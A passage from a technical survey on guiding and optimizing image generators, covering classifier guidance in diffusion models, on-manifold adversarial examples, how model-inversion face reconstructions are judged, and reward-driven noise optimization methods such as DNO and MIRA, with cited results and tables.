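Here $s$ is the guidance scale, a number, rather than the score function $s(x)$. A large enough classifier term can compensate for an image's rarity, provided the image has a nonzero probability. With $s = 0$, the classifier has no influence and sampling produces ordinary images of any kind. With $s = 1$ and exact probabilities, Bayes' rule gives ordinary images of category $y$. As $s$ grows, sampling becomes more like a search for the images the classifier rates highest. The scale thus connects sampling from a learned distribution with maximizing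 a learned score, the two procedures in the dispute over generated faces.

The two-direction example shows how the terms balance. Suppose natural images typically vary by about 1 along $u$ and 0.1 along $v$, so that, apart from a constant,

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}u^2 - 50v^2.$$

The second term penalizes $v$. Nobody could write this penalty by hand for real images, but a generative model provides a learned version of it. The standard classifier's logit for "dog" as opposed to "cat" is $u + 10v$, while a robust classifier's is just $u$. For each case, the table gives the image that maximizes the weighted sum and the classifier's probability that it shows a dog.

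| Scale $s$ | Standard: $u$ | Standard: $v$ | Standard: probability | Robust: $u$ | Robust: $v$ | Robust: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.034 | 66% | 0.40 | 0 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.06 | 0.106 | 89% | 1.63 | 0 | 84% |
| 100 | 1.96 | 0.196 | 98% | 3.36 | 0 | 97% |

With the standard classifier, half of the rise in the logit comes from $v$ at every scale. At $s = 100$, the image has about twice the typical off-manifold variation. The robust classifier gives slightly lower probabilities, but the images are more dog-like because only increasing $u$ raises its score. The growth slows at high scales as the probability approaches 1. If the search used the logit instead, both $u$ and $v$ would grow in proportion to $s$.

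### Classifier guidance

A diffusion model can apply this soft constraint while it removes noise from an image. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, called the method classifier guidance. At each step, the model predicts a bell-shaped distribution for the slightly cleaner image, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. If $g$ is now the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x)$ at $\mu$, adding the classifier's influence gives

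$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) + s\,(x-\mu)^\top g.$$

Completing the square turns this into another Gaussian with the same covariance but a new mean, $\mu + s\Sigma g$. The program therefore only has to shift the mean at each step before drawing the next image. The classifier that it uses is trained on images with the same kinds of noise.

The covariance $\Sigma$ multiplies the classifier's gradient, as $JJ^\top$ does in latent search. But in the simplest diffusion models $\Sigma$ is the same in every direction, so it does not filter the gradient. Any noise in the classifier's gradient enters the image, and the model has to remove it in later steps.

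Dhariwal and Nichol tried guidance on two models, first one trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels and then one trained with the labels. With the first model and a guidance scale of 1, the classifier gave the final images about a 50 percent probability of belonging to the intended category, but the images did not look like it. A larger scale raised the probability to nearly 100 percent and made the images convincing.

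| Model | Scale | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | No guidance | 26.2 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without labels | 1 | 33.0 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without labels | 10 | 12.0 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With labels | No guidance | 10.9 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With labels | 1 | 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With labels | 10 | 9.1 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones. Raising the scale from 1 to 10 increased precision and reduced recall for both models, so the images became more typical of their category but less varied. FID, which depends on both qualities, was best at an intermediate scale for the model with labels.

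Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved in *What does guidance do?* that classifier guidance with scale $s$ does not generally sample from a distribution proportional to $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^s$, contrary to Dhariwal and Nichol's description. The sampler combines the two terms separately at each noise level, and when $s$ is not 1, these combinations don't correspond to noisy versions of a single distribution. In the cases they analysed, larger scales moved samples toward the edge of the category's range. They also proved that if the diffusion model's score has any error, a large enough scale pushes samples outside that range.

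Cao, Wu and Chandramoorthy (2026) later proved in *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance* that guided samples almost always stay close to the range of the data if the scores are exact. This assumption makes their result compatible with the earlier one, despite the apparent contradiction. Trained models always have some error, so the practical question is how large the guidance scale can be before that error matters.

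### Why a robust classifier guides better

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, pointed out that repeatedly following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack. FID and the Inception Score also rely on a classifier, so guidance might improve these scores by fooling that classifier instead of improving the images. To test this, Ho and Salimans removed the guiding classifier and moved the model's prediction for a category further from its prediction without a category. They obtained a similar trade-off between quality and variety, which is evidence that the benefits of guidance do not depend on fooling a classifier. Why their method works is still unsettled. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) reports that, at the usual scales, the method makes the model's individual predictions worse while the samples improve.

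Classifier guidance still depends on the quality of the classifier's gradients, and *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) notes that accurate labels do not guarantee useful gradients. Training the classifier on noisy images helps somewhat. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) reports that classifiers without this training are more likely to produce adversarial gradients. But *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) found that an ordinary classifier can match or beat a specially trained one if it receives the diffusion model's estimate of the clean image instead of the noisy image.

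In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) trained the guiding classifier adversarially. They added a random amount of noise to each training image, then searched within an L2 radius of 0.5 for a change that would make the classifier mislabel it. They stopped each search as soon as it succeeded, because full-strength attacks on very noisy images could overwhelm the classifier early in training.

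One argument for robust training rests on Srinivas and Fleuret's result about shifted logits, which does not apply to the log-probabilities that guidance uses. The argument from off-manifold slopes is stronger. If the classifier adds less noise at each step, the diffusion model has less to remove, and a given guidance scale moves the image further toward the category.

Kawar and colleagues compared their robust classifier with Dhariwal and Nichol's standard one on 128 by 128 ImageNet images, using the same diffusion model and the best guidance scale for each classifier. The robust classifier improved FID from 2.97 to 2.85 and precision from 0.78 to 0.82, but recall fell from 0.59 to 0.56. It worked best at a scale of 1, the value that Bayes' rule gives when the classifier's probabilities are exact, while the standard classifier worked best at 0.5.

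They also showed people 200 pairs of images, each pair generated from the same category and initial noise, and asked which image was more realistic and better matched the category. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4 percent favoured the robust classifier, 32.4 percent favoured the standard one and the rest expressed no preference. This difference is much smaller than in pixel search. The standard classifier had been trained on noisy images, and the diffusion model was conditioned on the category and could produce a reasonable image without guidance.

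## Natural-looking images that still fool the classifier

A generator filters most of the noise out of the classifier's gradient, so searching the generator's latents usually produces a natural-looking image. The classifier may still misclassify it, because classifiers also make mistakes on the data manifold. An on-manifold adversarial example is an input that a search has changed so that the classifier now gets it wrong, even though the input is still on the manifold and has the same true label.

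Nobody has an exact description of the manifold of photographs, so it is hard to prove that a particular image lies on it. Several researchers have therefore used artificial tasks in which they know the manifold exactly.

### Errors on a known manifold

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell which of two spheres a point is on. The spheres have the same centre in 500-dimensional space, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million random points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones.

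Next they looked for errors by gradient ascent on the loss, rescaling the point after each step so that it stayed on its own sphere and kept its true label. The search still found errors, at an average distance of only 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

On a high-dimensional sphere, very rare errors can be close to almost every point. Each coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Suppose a classifier is wrong on about 1 percent of the inner sphere, and all the errors lie in a cap around the pole where the first coordinate is largest. The cap begins where the first coordinate is about 0.10, which is 2.33 standard deviations above zero. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so it is about 0.10 away from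 the cap.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that every other arrangement of the same number of errors puts them at least as close on average. If the error rate is $\mu$, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 million raises this limit only from 0.10 to 0.23.

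The theorem does not make errors inevitable. After training on 50 million points, a simpler network whose form suits the task separated the spheres perfectly, and the search found no errors in the original type of network either when there were fewer than 100 dimensions. The theorem also explains little about real pictures. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contained 1 percent of the images and was 6.59 away from a typical image. An ordinary digit classifier had a lower error rate, 0.7 percent, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away.

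Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, ran a similar search on pictures of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. Because the program that drew the letters was differentiable, the search could adjust each letter's shift, shear, scale and rotation. It found letters the classifier got wrong, but these were much harder to find than errors caused by changing pixels directly. The closest valid picture to a pixel-perturbed letter was nearly always the original, so the pixel attacks left the manifold of valid pictures almost at a right angle.

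Stutz and colleagues then varied the training set from 250 to 40,000 images. More data reduced both the test error and the success of the latent attack, but hardly affected the pixel attack. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary test errors found by deliberate search.

### Errors that people might make too

If that is right, a classifier trained on enough data should have few on-manifold errors left. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested this by training a network to tell whether the curve in a small picture crosses itself. After training on 66 million pictures, the network reached 98.75 percent accuracy. Their program recomputed the true label after every attack, so if an attack made a curve cross itself, the correct answer changed too.

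Among nine sizes of latent attack, the most effective left accuracy at 94.8 percent. A pixel attack that was hard to see reduced accuracy to 12.86 percent. Larger latent attacks were no more effective, because they turned the curve into a different one that was often easier to classify.

The errors also differed in how ambiguous the curves were. Among ordinary test errors, 53 percent were very close to a point where the true label changes, compared with 6 percent of all curves. Errors from the latent attack were also closer to such a point than typical curves, and many showed near-crossings that a person might misjudge. Kindermans and Staats call these errors excusable. But the latent attack still raised the error rate from 1.25 to 5.2 percent, and some of its errors were far from any ambiguous case. The pixel attack could fool the classifier on almost any curve, even when the right answer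 was obvious.

Kindermans and Staats say their study differs from the earlier ones mainly in that its two categories meet. A curve can change gradually from not crossing itself to crossing, so there are hard cases where a good classifier's errors can be concentrated. An empty gap separates the spheres, so no error can be excused by an ambiguous point. Stutz and colleagues also treated their categories as separate.

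The amount of training data also matters. With about 33,000 training pictures, the curve classifier was only 89.35 percent accurate. But Gilmer and colleagues used 50 million points and still found errors near typical points, so the amount of data cannot fully explain the errors. The number of dimensions may account for some of the remaining difference, though neither study tested this. The curve program has 1,200 latents, but many settings draw nearly the same curve, so the pictures probably vary in far fewer independent ways.

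### When the manifold is learned

For photographs, the search has to use a learned generator, and the results look much worse. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) attacked standard and adversarially trained classifiers through generators. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy under these attacks.

| Classifier | Data | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
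|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | CIFAR-10 | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| Adversarially trained | CIFAR-10 | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| Standard | ImageNet | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Adversarially trained | ImageNet | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Adversarial training gave much less protection against the latent attack than against the pixel attack. This is unsurprising, because a small move in latent space can change many pixels by more than the radius used in training.

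These figures are not directly comparable with the 94.8 percent for curves, because these classifiers had far less training data for a much harder task. Xiao and colleagues also assumed that each image still belonged to the category they had given the generator, whereas Kindermans and Staats recomputed the label. Some of the supposed errors may therefore be images whose content really changed. Others may lie slightly off the true manifold, since a learned generator is imperfect.

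In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues used no generator and restricted pixel changes to the 500 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most. A standard classifier's accuracy fell to 12 percent, compared with 22 percent when they used the 500 directions of least variation. This agrees with Peng and colleagues' finding that a face recognizer's gradient was slightly steeper, per direction, along the manifold than off it. But a flat set of directions only crudely approximates the manifold.

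Searching latents also does not guarantee that the result will look natural to people. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports a study in which eight participants judged its images to be unmodified 19.0 percent of the time, images from an older diffusion-based attack 57.0 percent of the time, and actual unmodified images 91.5 percent of the time.

Optimizing an image to fool a classifier sometimes adds the target class to the picture, so a classifier that predicts that class is correct. *NatADiff* (2025), which steers a diffusion model toward images that classifiers mislabel, kept its guidance weak because stronger guidance occasionally had this effect. Counting how often a classifier is fooled therefore requires a reliable way to determine what each image shows.

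### Reconstructed faces

Model inversion provides the largest test of this problem. Most researchers check a reconstructed face as Peng and colleagues did, by running a second classifier trained on the same private photographs to see whether it labels the face as the target person.

In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) compared this check with one using Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that accepts images and text. They gave Gemini each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target and asked whether they showed the same person. They tested 27 combinations of attack, network and data, four of which also included a defence. The table shows the share of reconstructions that each check accepted for a selection of these combinations.

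| Attack | Private photographs | Generator trained on | Second classifier | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.39% | 28.37% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.85% | 34.46% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.50% | 1.56% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | CelebA, other people | 98.73% | 73.73% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.67% | 48.47% |
| PPA | Stanford Dogs | AFHQ | 81.98% | 74.58% |

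PPA is the attack by Struppek and colleagues described earlier, and the other two also search through a GAN. FaceScrub and CelebA contain photographs of celebrities, FFHQ contains 70,000 photographs of faces from Flickr, and MetFaces contains 1,336 faces from works of art. In the last row, the target was a dog breed instead of a person. Gemini accepted less than 80 percent of the reconstructions in every combination, even where the second classifier accepted nearly all of them.

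In the first row, the second classifier accepted 94.58 percent of the reconstructions that Gemini accepted and 90.09 percent of those that Gemini rejected. Passing the second classifier therefore raised the chance that Gemini accepted a reconstruction only slightly, from 28.4 to 29.4 percent.

The second classifier can also rank methods in the wrong order. Ho and colleagues examined a defence that trains a network on public pictures, then freezes its early layers and trains only the later ones on private photographs. It cut the attack's success rate from 84.69 to 34.17 percent as measured by the second classifier, but only from 28.68 to 25.09 percent as measured by Gemini. Another defence, which removes some of the network's shortcut connections between layers, allowed a higher success rate than the first when measured by the second classifier (43.47 percent) but a lower one by Gemini's measure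 (19.46 percent).

### How far to trust the judge

These conclusions depend on Gemini's accuracy. On real FaceScrub photographs, it recognized 93.84 percent of matching pairs and wrongly accepted 4.41 percent of pairs showing different people.

Reconstructions are harder to judge. Ho and colleagues had four people label each of 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16 percent of the reconstructions that people accepted and 22.88 percent of those they rejected, so it wrongly accepted reconstructions more often than it wrongly rejected them.

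One can correct for this. If $p$ is the true share of successes, $a$ is the share of them that Gemini accepts and $b$ is the share of failures it accepts, then its overall acceptance rate is

$$q = a\,p + b\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q-b}{a-b}.$$

For the attack with $q = 28.37$ percent, correcting for the error rates on real photographs gives a true success rate of about 27 percent, and correcting for those on reconstructions gives about 8 percent. The 8 percent figure is very rough because it uses error rates pooled over ten setups. These rates clearly vary between setups, since Gemini accepted only 1.56 percent of the MetFaces reconstructions in total. But neither correction brings the result closer to 91 percent.

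Ho and colleagues also varied the question and got an average of 29.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, for what appears to be the same attack. Gemini 2.5 gave 29.08 percent, which is modest support because two versions of one company's model may share the same errors.

The human labels also suggest that the problem may be smaller than it appears from Gemini's labels. Measured against the human labels, the second classifier had a false-positive rate of 43.70 percent and Gemini had one of 15.13 percent. (Ho and colleagues do not explain why Gemini's rate differs from the 22.88 percent above.) The classifier's rate is still high, but it is about half the rate measured against Gemini's labels for the first attack. These two rates are not strictly comparable, because the human sample covers several attacks and leaves out the pictures on which people disagreed.

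### A generator that cannot draw the target

Replacing FFHQ with MetFaces made the generator a poor match for the private photographs, and Gemini's acceptance fell from 34.46 to 1.56 percent, a drop of 95 percent. The second classifier's acceptance fell by only about a quarter.

The two-direction example shows how this could happen. In the score $u + 10v$, let $u$ now stand for real resemblance to the target. If a generator can change $u$ freely and leaks into $v$ at a rate of 0.1, each direction provides half the gain in the score. If a mismatched generator can change $u$ at a rate of only 0.1 as well, the gains are proportional to $0.1^2 = 0.01$ for $u$ and $(10 \times 0.1)^2 = 1$ for $v$. Then 99 percent of the gain comes from $v$, even though the leak is no larger than before.

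Part of the fall may have a simpler cause in the instructions given to Gemini. Ho and colleagues told it to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyles and glasses, but not for the difference between a photograph and a painting, so it might reject a painted face that a person would recognize as a fair portrait.

A smaller mismatch had a similar effect without this complication. In seven comparisons, Ho and colleagues attacked CelebA networks once with a generator trained on other people from CelebA and once with a generator trained on FFHQ. Both generators produce photographic faces. With the FFHQ generator, Gemini's acceptance rate was 25 to 35 percentage points lower, and the second classifier's was 10 to 31 points lower.

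### Why the errors transfer

Ho and colleagues believe that many of these false positives contain adversarial features that fool both classifiers. Part of their argument is formal. In what they call a Type I adversarial example, an input $x'$ really differs from $x$, but the classifier $f$ gives both the same label:

$$f(x') = f(x), \qquad f^*(x') \neq f^*(x),$$

where $f^*$ is an ideal classifier. A false positive in model inversion satisfies the same two conditions. This follows from the definitions, however, and would be equally true of an honest case of mistaken identity. It does not show what caused the error.

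A transfer test provides better evidence. Ho and colleagues took reconstructions marked as failures in their annotation and ran them through a second classifier that was not used in the search. It classified 89.04 percent of them as the target person. As a control, they paired random FFHQ photographs with random FaceScrub names, and the same classifier's prediction matched the name only 0.94 percent of the time. For another classifier with a different architecture, the rates were 73.95 and 0.22 percent.

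These results show that the two classifiers share errors, but partial likeness could also explain those errors. A reconstruction might have the target's age, hair colour and face shape without looking like the same person. The second classifier must assign each image to one of 530 people, with no "none of them" option, so it may pick the target because the other 529 fit less well. The control photographs were less likely to have this partial likeness, because no search had made them resemble the person whose name they were given, and many would not even have matched in age or sex.

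A fairer control would use real photographs of lookalikes, chosen because people find them similar to the target. If the second classifier accepted most of those too, partial likeness would be enough to explain the transfer. If it rejected them, the case for adversarial features would be much stronger.

Results from the defence that trains only the later layers offer some evidence for Ho and colleagues' reading of many of the failures, though they cannot give the proportion. Gemini's acceptance rate hardly changed under the defence, which suggests that the reconstructions resembled their targets about as much as before. But among the reconstructions Gemini rejected, the share that passed the second classifier fell from 82.71 to 31.27 percent. Visible likeness should have transferred equally well with or without the defence, while features that both networks had learned would transfer less,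 because the defence keeps the early layers from training on the private photographs.

The shared features might also carry real information about the person that humans cannot see, like the faint but useful patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) tests for such features by giving the same reconstructions to a standard and an adversarially trained classifier. Both should identify the person from a visible likeness, but only the standard classifier should do so from a fragile pattern. The two may also disagree partly because adversarial training often lowers accuracy.

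### What agreement between classifiers can prove

Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion from transfer. *DiffMI* (2025) argues that a match on face recognizers not used in the search is stronger evidence that the attack recovered the person's identity. It adds that attackers may want to use the same image to impersonate someone on several systems. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) also uses a separate face recognizer to decide whether a reconstruction succeeded.

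The score is reasonable for impersonation, where an image succeeds if it gets past another face recognizer, whether or not a person sees a likeness. But it is the wrong measure of whether someone could learn what a private individual looks like, because the same image may reveal nothing about that person's appearance.

A second model trained on the same data is a weak check on visible likeness, though, because similar data and the same task encourage both models to rely on the same features and so make related errors. The second model's accuracy on photographs does not reveal this problem. The classifier that wrongly accepted fewer than 1 percent of unrelated faces accepted nearly 90 percent of failed reconstructions, because the search had selected those pictures for scoring highly on a similar network. The same concern applies to policies trained against one reward model and checked with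 another.

The results also affect the evidence on gradient alignment. Peng and colleagues relied on this check when they reported that better-aligned gradients made an attack slightly more successful. Such a small gain could come from better likenesses or from errors that transfer slightly more often. Only people, or a judge tested against people on reconstructed faces, could distinguish the two.

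## What happens when latents are pushed into unlikely regions

The misclassified faces came from a generator that was working normally. A long search through latents can also make the generator itself fail. A generator is trained to turn random noise into natural images, but not to handle latents that random noise almost never produces. When a search reaches such latents, the generator no longer constrains it to natural images.

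### Where random noise lies

Suppose a generator takes $n$ latents, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared length of the latent vector is a sum of $n$ squares, each averaging 1, so the length is close to $\sqrt{n}$. The standard deviation of the length is only about 0.7, however large $n$ is. FLUX, a recent image generator, takes 65,536 latents, so nearly every draw has a length between 254 and 258.

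The probability density is nevertheless highest at the all-zero vector, whose length is 0. Density is probability per unit of volume, and there is very little volume near the centre of a high-dimensional space. The density of the length $r$ takes both effects into account:

$$p(r) \propto r^{\,n-1} e^{-r^2/2}.$$

The first factor grows with the available volume and the second shrinks with distance, and their product peaks at $r = \sqrt{n-1}$. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but an actual run will have about 600 heads. The region that contains nearly all draws is called the typical set.

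A noise vector can have the right length and still be atypical. Sorting the entries of a random draw from smallest to largest changes neither its length nor its density, but a random draw would almost never come out sorted. In typical noise, the value at one position does not help predict the value next to it.

*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates both problems in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt "black duck". All-zero noise gave an image with nothing discernible. Drawing a quarter of the noise vector at random and repeating it four times gave a vector with about the right length but strongly correlated entries, and the image was again poor. *StressDream* (2026), which steers video-generation models, reports people becoming blurry or turning into vehicles when the noise leaves the typical set, even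 where its density is high.

In the dispute over generated faces, StyleGAN2-ADA produced an ordinary face from the all-zero vector, even though that vector is also atypical: randomly drawn vectors of 512 latents have lengths near 22.6. An atypical input can still give a good output, but training doesn't ensure it. The difference between the two models probably lies in how they use their latents. StyleGAN's latents are an abstract code, and its output may vary smoothly enough to give a sensible face at the centre. Stable Diffusion's noise is laid out like an image, and the model estimates at each step how much of its input is noise, so an input with no noise is unlike anything it has learned to process. The face therefore shows that StyleGAN2-ADA can produce a good image from its central latent, but not that the most probable input is representative.

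### Direct Noise Optimization

Nothing keeps a search in the typical set if leaving it raises the score. Tang and colleagues studied this with Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), a latent search for diffusion models. Their sampler starts from random noise and adds a little more at each of 50 denoising steps. DNO draws all this noise, generates an image, and backpropagates the reward gradient through all 50 steps. It then adjusts the noise to raise the reward $r(M(z))$, where $M(z)$ is the image produced from noise $z$, and generates the image again.

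Tang and colleagues proved that each update raises the average reward if the steps are small enough and the reward changes smoothly with the noise. The proof concerns only the reward, so it also holds when the search is ruining the images.

They first showed the danger with a small diffusion model that produces points in a flat ring, between 0.8 and 1.2 from the centre. The reward was

$$r(x) = -(x_1 - 1.4)^2 - (x_2 - 1.4)^2,$$

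which is highest at $(1.4, 1.4)$, about 1.98 from the centre and well outside the ring. A search confined to the ring would stop near $(0.85, 0.85)$. After 1,000 gradient steps, every sample had left the ring.

The second example used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt "black duck" and rewarded brightness, the average value of all pixels. After about 20 steps the duck looked blue, and after 50 it was white. The white duck is not an adversarial optimum, because the final image was bright. It no longer matched the prompt, which played no part in the reward.

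### Keeping the noise typical

Tang and colleagues attributed such failures to noise that had drifted into improbable regions, where the network makes large errors. They added a penalty that tests whether the noise still looks random. It divides the noise into $m$ short vectors $z_i$ with $k$ entries each, usually two, and computes

$$M_1 = \left\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_i z_i \right\rVert, \qquad M_2 = \left\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_i z_i z_i^\top - I \right\rVert.$$

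For typical noise, $M_1$ is near zero because the entries average zero, and $M_2$ is near zero because they have the right spread and no correlation. Standard inequalities give upper limits, $p_1$ and $p_2$, on the probability that random noise would produce values this large. The search then maximizes

$$r(M(z)) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_\Pi\left[\log p_1 + \log p_2\right],$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\Pi$ is a random reordering of the entries, which would leave real noise just as random.

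For example, adding 0.1 to each of 16,384 latents raises the typical length of the latent vector only from 128 to 128.6, which is within the normal range. But the average of that many random draws is rarely more than 0.02 from zero, so an average of 0.1 is very unlikely to occur by chance. With $k = 2$, $p_1$ falls to about $3 \times 10^{-18}$.

The penalty slowed the search slightly in tests that rewarded brightness for black animals or darkness for white ones, but the images matched their prompts better throughout, as measured by CLIP and a second image-text model. At the same reward, the animals were less likely to have changed colour. Some images reached a high reward through a pure white or black background instead, which satisfies both the reward and the prompt.

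The penalty mattered less for rewards learned from human ratings, such as the Aesthetic Score, a network's prediction of how attractive people would find an image. Still, raising the Aesthetic Score without the penalty lowered the scores from two other models of human preference, and the penalty prevented this. Tang and colleagues suggested that the Aesthetic Score is already low for badly distorted images.

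Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) found Tang and colleagues' penalty less reliable. In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, they started from a checkerboard instead of random noise and tested which penalties could make it resemble typical noise. Penalties on the vector's length or the spread of its entries left a strong checkerboard even after 10,000 steps. Tang and colleagues' penalty did better, but some of the pattern remained and the image had unnatural textures.

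A large enough reward can also outweigh any penalty of this kind, as *NoiseTilt* (2026) points out for several methods. *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (2026) reports that when searches without access to the reward's gradient fail, the length of the noise vector has often drifted out of its normal range.

In *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, Hwang and Sung (2026) replaced the penalty with a hard constraint. Their method splits the noise into waves and gives each group of 16 the combined strength expected of random noise, much as MACO fixes the strength of every wave in an image. It applies this correction to both the gradient and the noise at every step. On FLUX, 200 steps raised the Aesthetic Score from 5.99 to 8.91, compared with 7.02 for Tang and colleagues' penalty. PickScore, another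 model of human preference, hardly changed under either method. This stability is only modest evidence of quality, because two models of human preference may share errors, as the two face classifiers did.

### Penalizing changes in the image

No list of tests can cover every way of being untypical. Adding the same amount to every latent moves the noise in one direction, which $M_1$ checks. Suppose the search instead moves the noise 10 units in a direction with no visible pattern. The length rises from 128 to 128.4 and the averages barely change, so the noise passes the tests. Yet the chance of a random draw lying that far out in that direction is below $10^{-23}$. If moving in that direction turns the image black, noise that looks typical will produce an image the generator would almost never make by chance.

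Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, concluded that the constraint should apply to the images instead of the noise. Their formal argument is that two similar noise vectors can lead to very different images. They considered a simple random process in place of a diffusion model,

$$x_{t-1} = \theta x_t + \epsilon_t,$$

where each step multiplies the current value by $\theta$ and adds fresh noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. After many steps from starting points $z_1$ and $z_2$, the KL divergence between the two distributions of outcomes, a measure of how much they differ, is approximately

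$$\frac{\theta^2 - 1}{2\sigma^2}\,(z_1 - z_2)^2.$$

If the starting points differ by 0.1 and $\sigma = 1$, the divergence is 0.015 for $\theta = 2$ but about 50 for $\theta = 100$, so no single limit on the change in noise is safe for every model. In any one model of this kind, though, a small enough change still has a small effect. The argument also doesn't apply to DNO's penalty, which lets the noise move far from its starting point as long as it still looks random. The untested directions are a more direct objection to that penalty.

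MIRA starts from random noise $z_0$ and maximizes

$$r(x_0) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(x_0 \mid z)\,\Vert\,p(x_0 \mid z_0)\,\right],$$

where $x_0$ is the finished image and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the KL penalty in weight training, this one limits how far a single search can change the images that its starting noise would normally produce. Nobody can compute this divergence exactly for images, so MIRA estimates it from the size of the diffusion model's score function at each denoising step. The estimate is rough. A true KL divergence is never negative, but this estimate can be, and Zhai and colleagues left open how closely it follows the real value.

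Zhai and colleagues compared MIRA with DNO, which they ran with its noise penalty. When they rewarded darkness, DNO produced almost completely black images and lost details such as the white cat in the prompt. MIRA darkened the images but kept more of what the prompt asked for. Tang and colleagues had obtained dark backgrounds with the animals intact using DNO, so the outcome may depend on settings such as the number of denoising steps, which was 100 in Zhai and colleagues' experiments and 50 in Tang and colleagues'.

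In one study, 100 volunteers compared images that MIRA and DNO had made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 while optimizing for the Aesthetic Score. MIRA won 80.30 percent of the comparisons, with each "neither/both" answer counted as half a win for both methods. With SDXL, a newer generator, and a different reward, MIRA won only 55.75 percent.

Zhai and colleagues designed MIRA and ran these comparisons themselves, and the results depend heavily on how far they let each search go. On average, MIRA raised the Aesthetic Score only from 5.37 to 5.65, while DNO raised it to 9.04. Part of MIRA's advantage may come from changing the images less. A fairer test would stop DNO when it reached MIRA's score and then ask people which images they preferred.

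### Best-of-$n$ sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling avoids untypical latents because every candidate is an ordinary sample from the generator. It draws $n$ random noise vectors, generates an image from each, and keeps the one with the highest reward. If a certain kind of image appears with probability $p$ in a single draw, the chance of selecting one is at most $np$. With 50 draws, a failure that occurs in one in a million images has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of being selected, however high its reward. Selection can still favour likely images that the reward model overrates.

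The same limit applies to good images. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 50 samples is on average 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above, and the best of a million is only 4.9 above. Tang and colleagues ran best-of-$n$ for ten minutes per prompt, enough for about 300 images, and reached an average Aesthetic Score of 6.53. DNO reached 7.20 in three minutes.

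Zhai and colleagues compared all three methods on 45 animal prompts. The table shows the average reward and, in brackets, how often GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, preferred the result to an unoptimized image.

| Method | Aesthetic Score | Brightness | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 5.37 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| Best of 50 | 6.11 (56%) | 0.11 (76%) | 0.35 (61%) |
| MIRA | 5.65 (60%) | 0.81 (91%) | 0.89 (89%) |
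| DNO | 9.04 (42%) | 0.95 (76%) | 1.04 (67%) |

Best-of-50 beat MIRA on the Aesthetic Score and took about 1.6 minutes per image, compared with MIRA's 5. GPT-4o preferred MIRA's images more often, but only by two prompts out of 45. DNO had by far the highest Aesthetic Score, yet GPT-4o usually preferred the unoptimized image to DNO's. GPT-4o was instructed to avoid vivid colours, extreme sharpening and completely black or white images, which are typical faults of DNO's results, so the comparison partly reflects that choice of criteria.

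The results were different for brightness and darkness. Very bright pictures of animals are so rare that 50 ordinary samples seldom include one. Gradient search can find them, and MIRA did so while preserving most of the prompt's content. Searching beyond ordinary samples therefore helps most clearly when the desired image is rare but the generator can still render it well.

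## How a pretrained policy limits the search in theory

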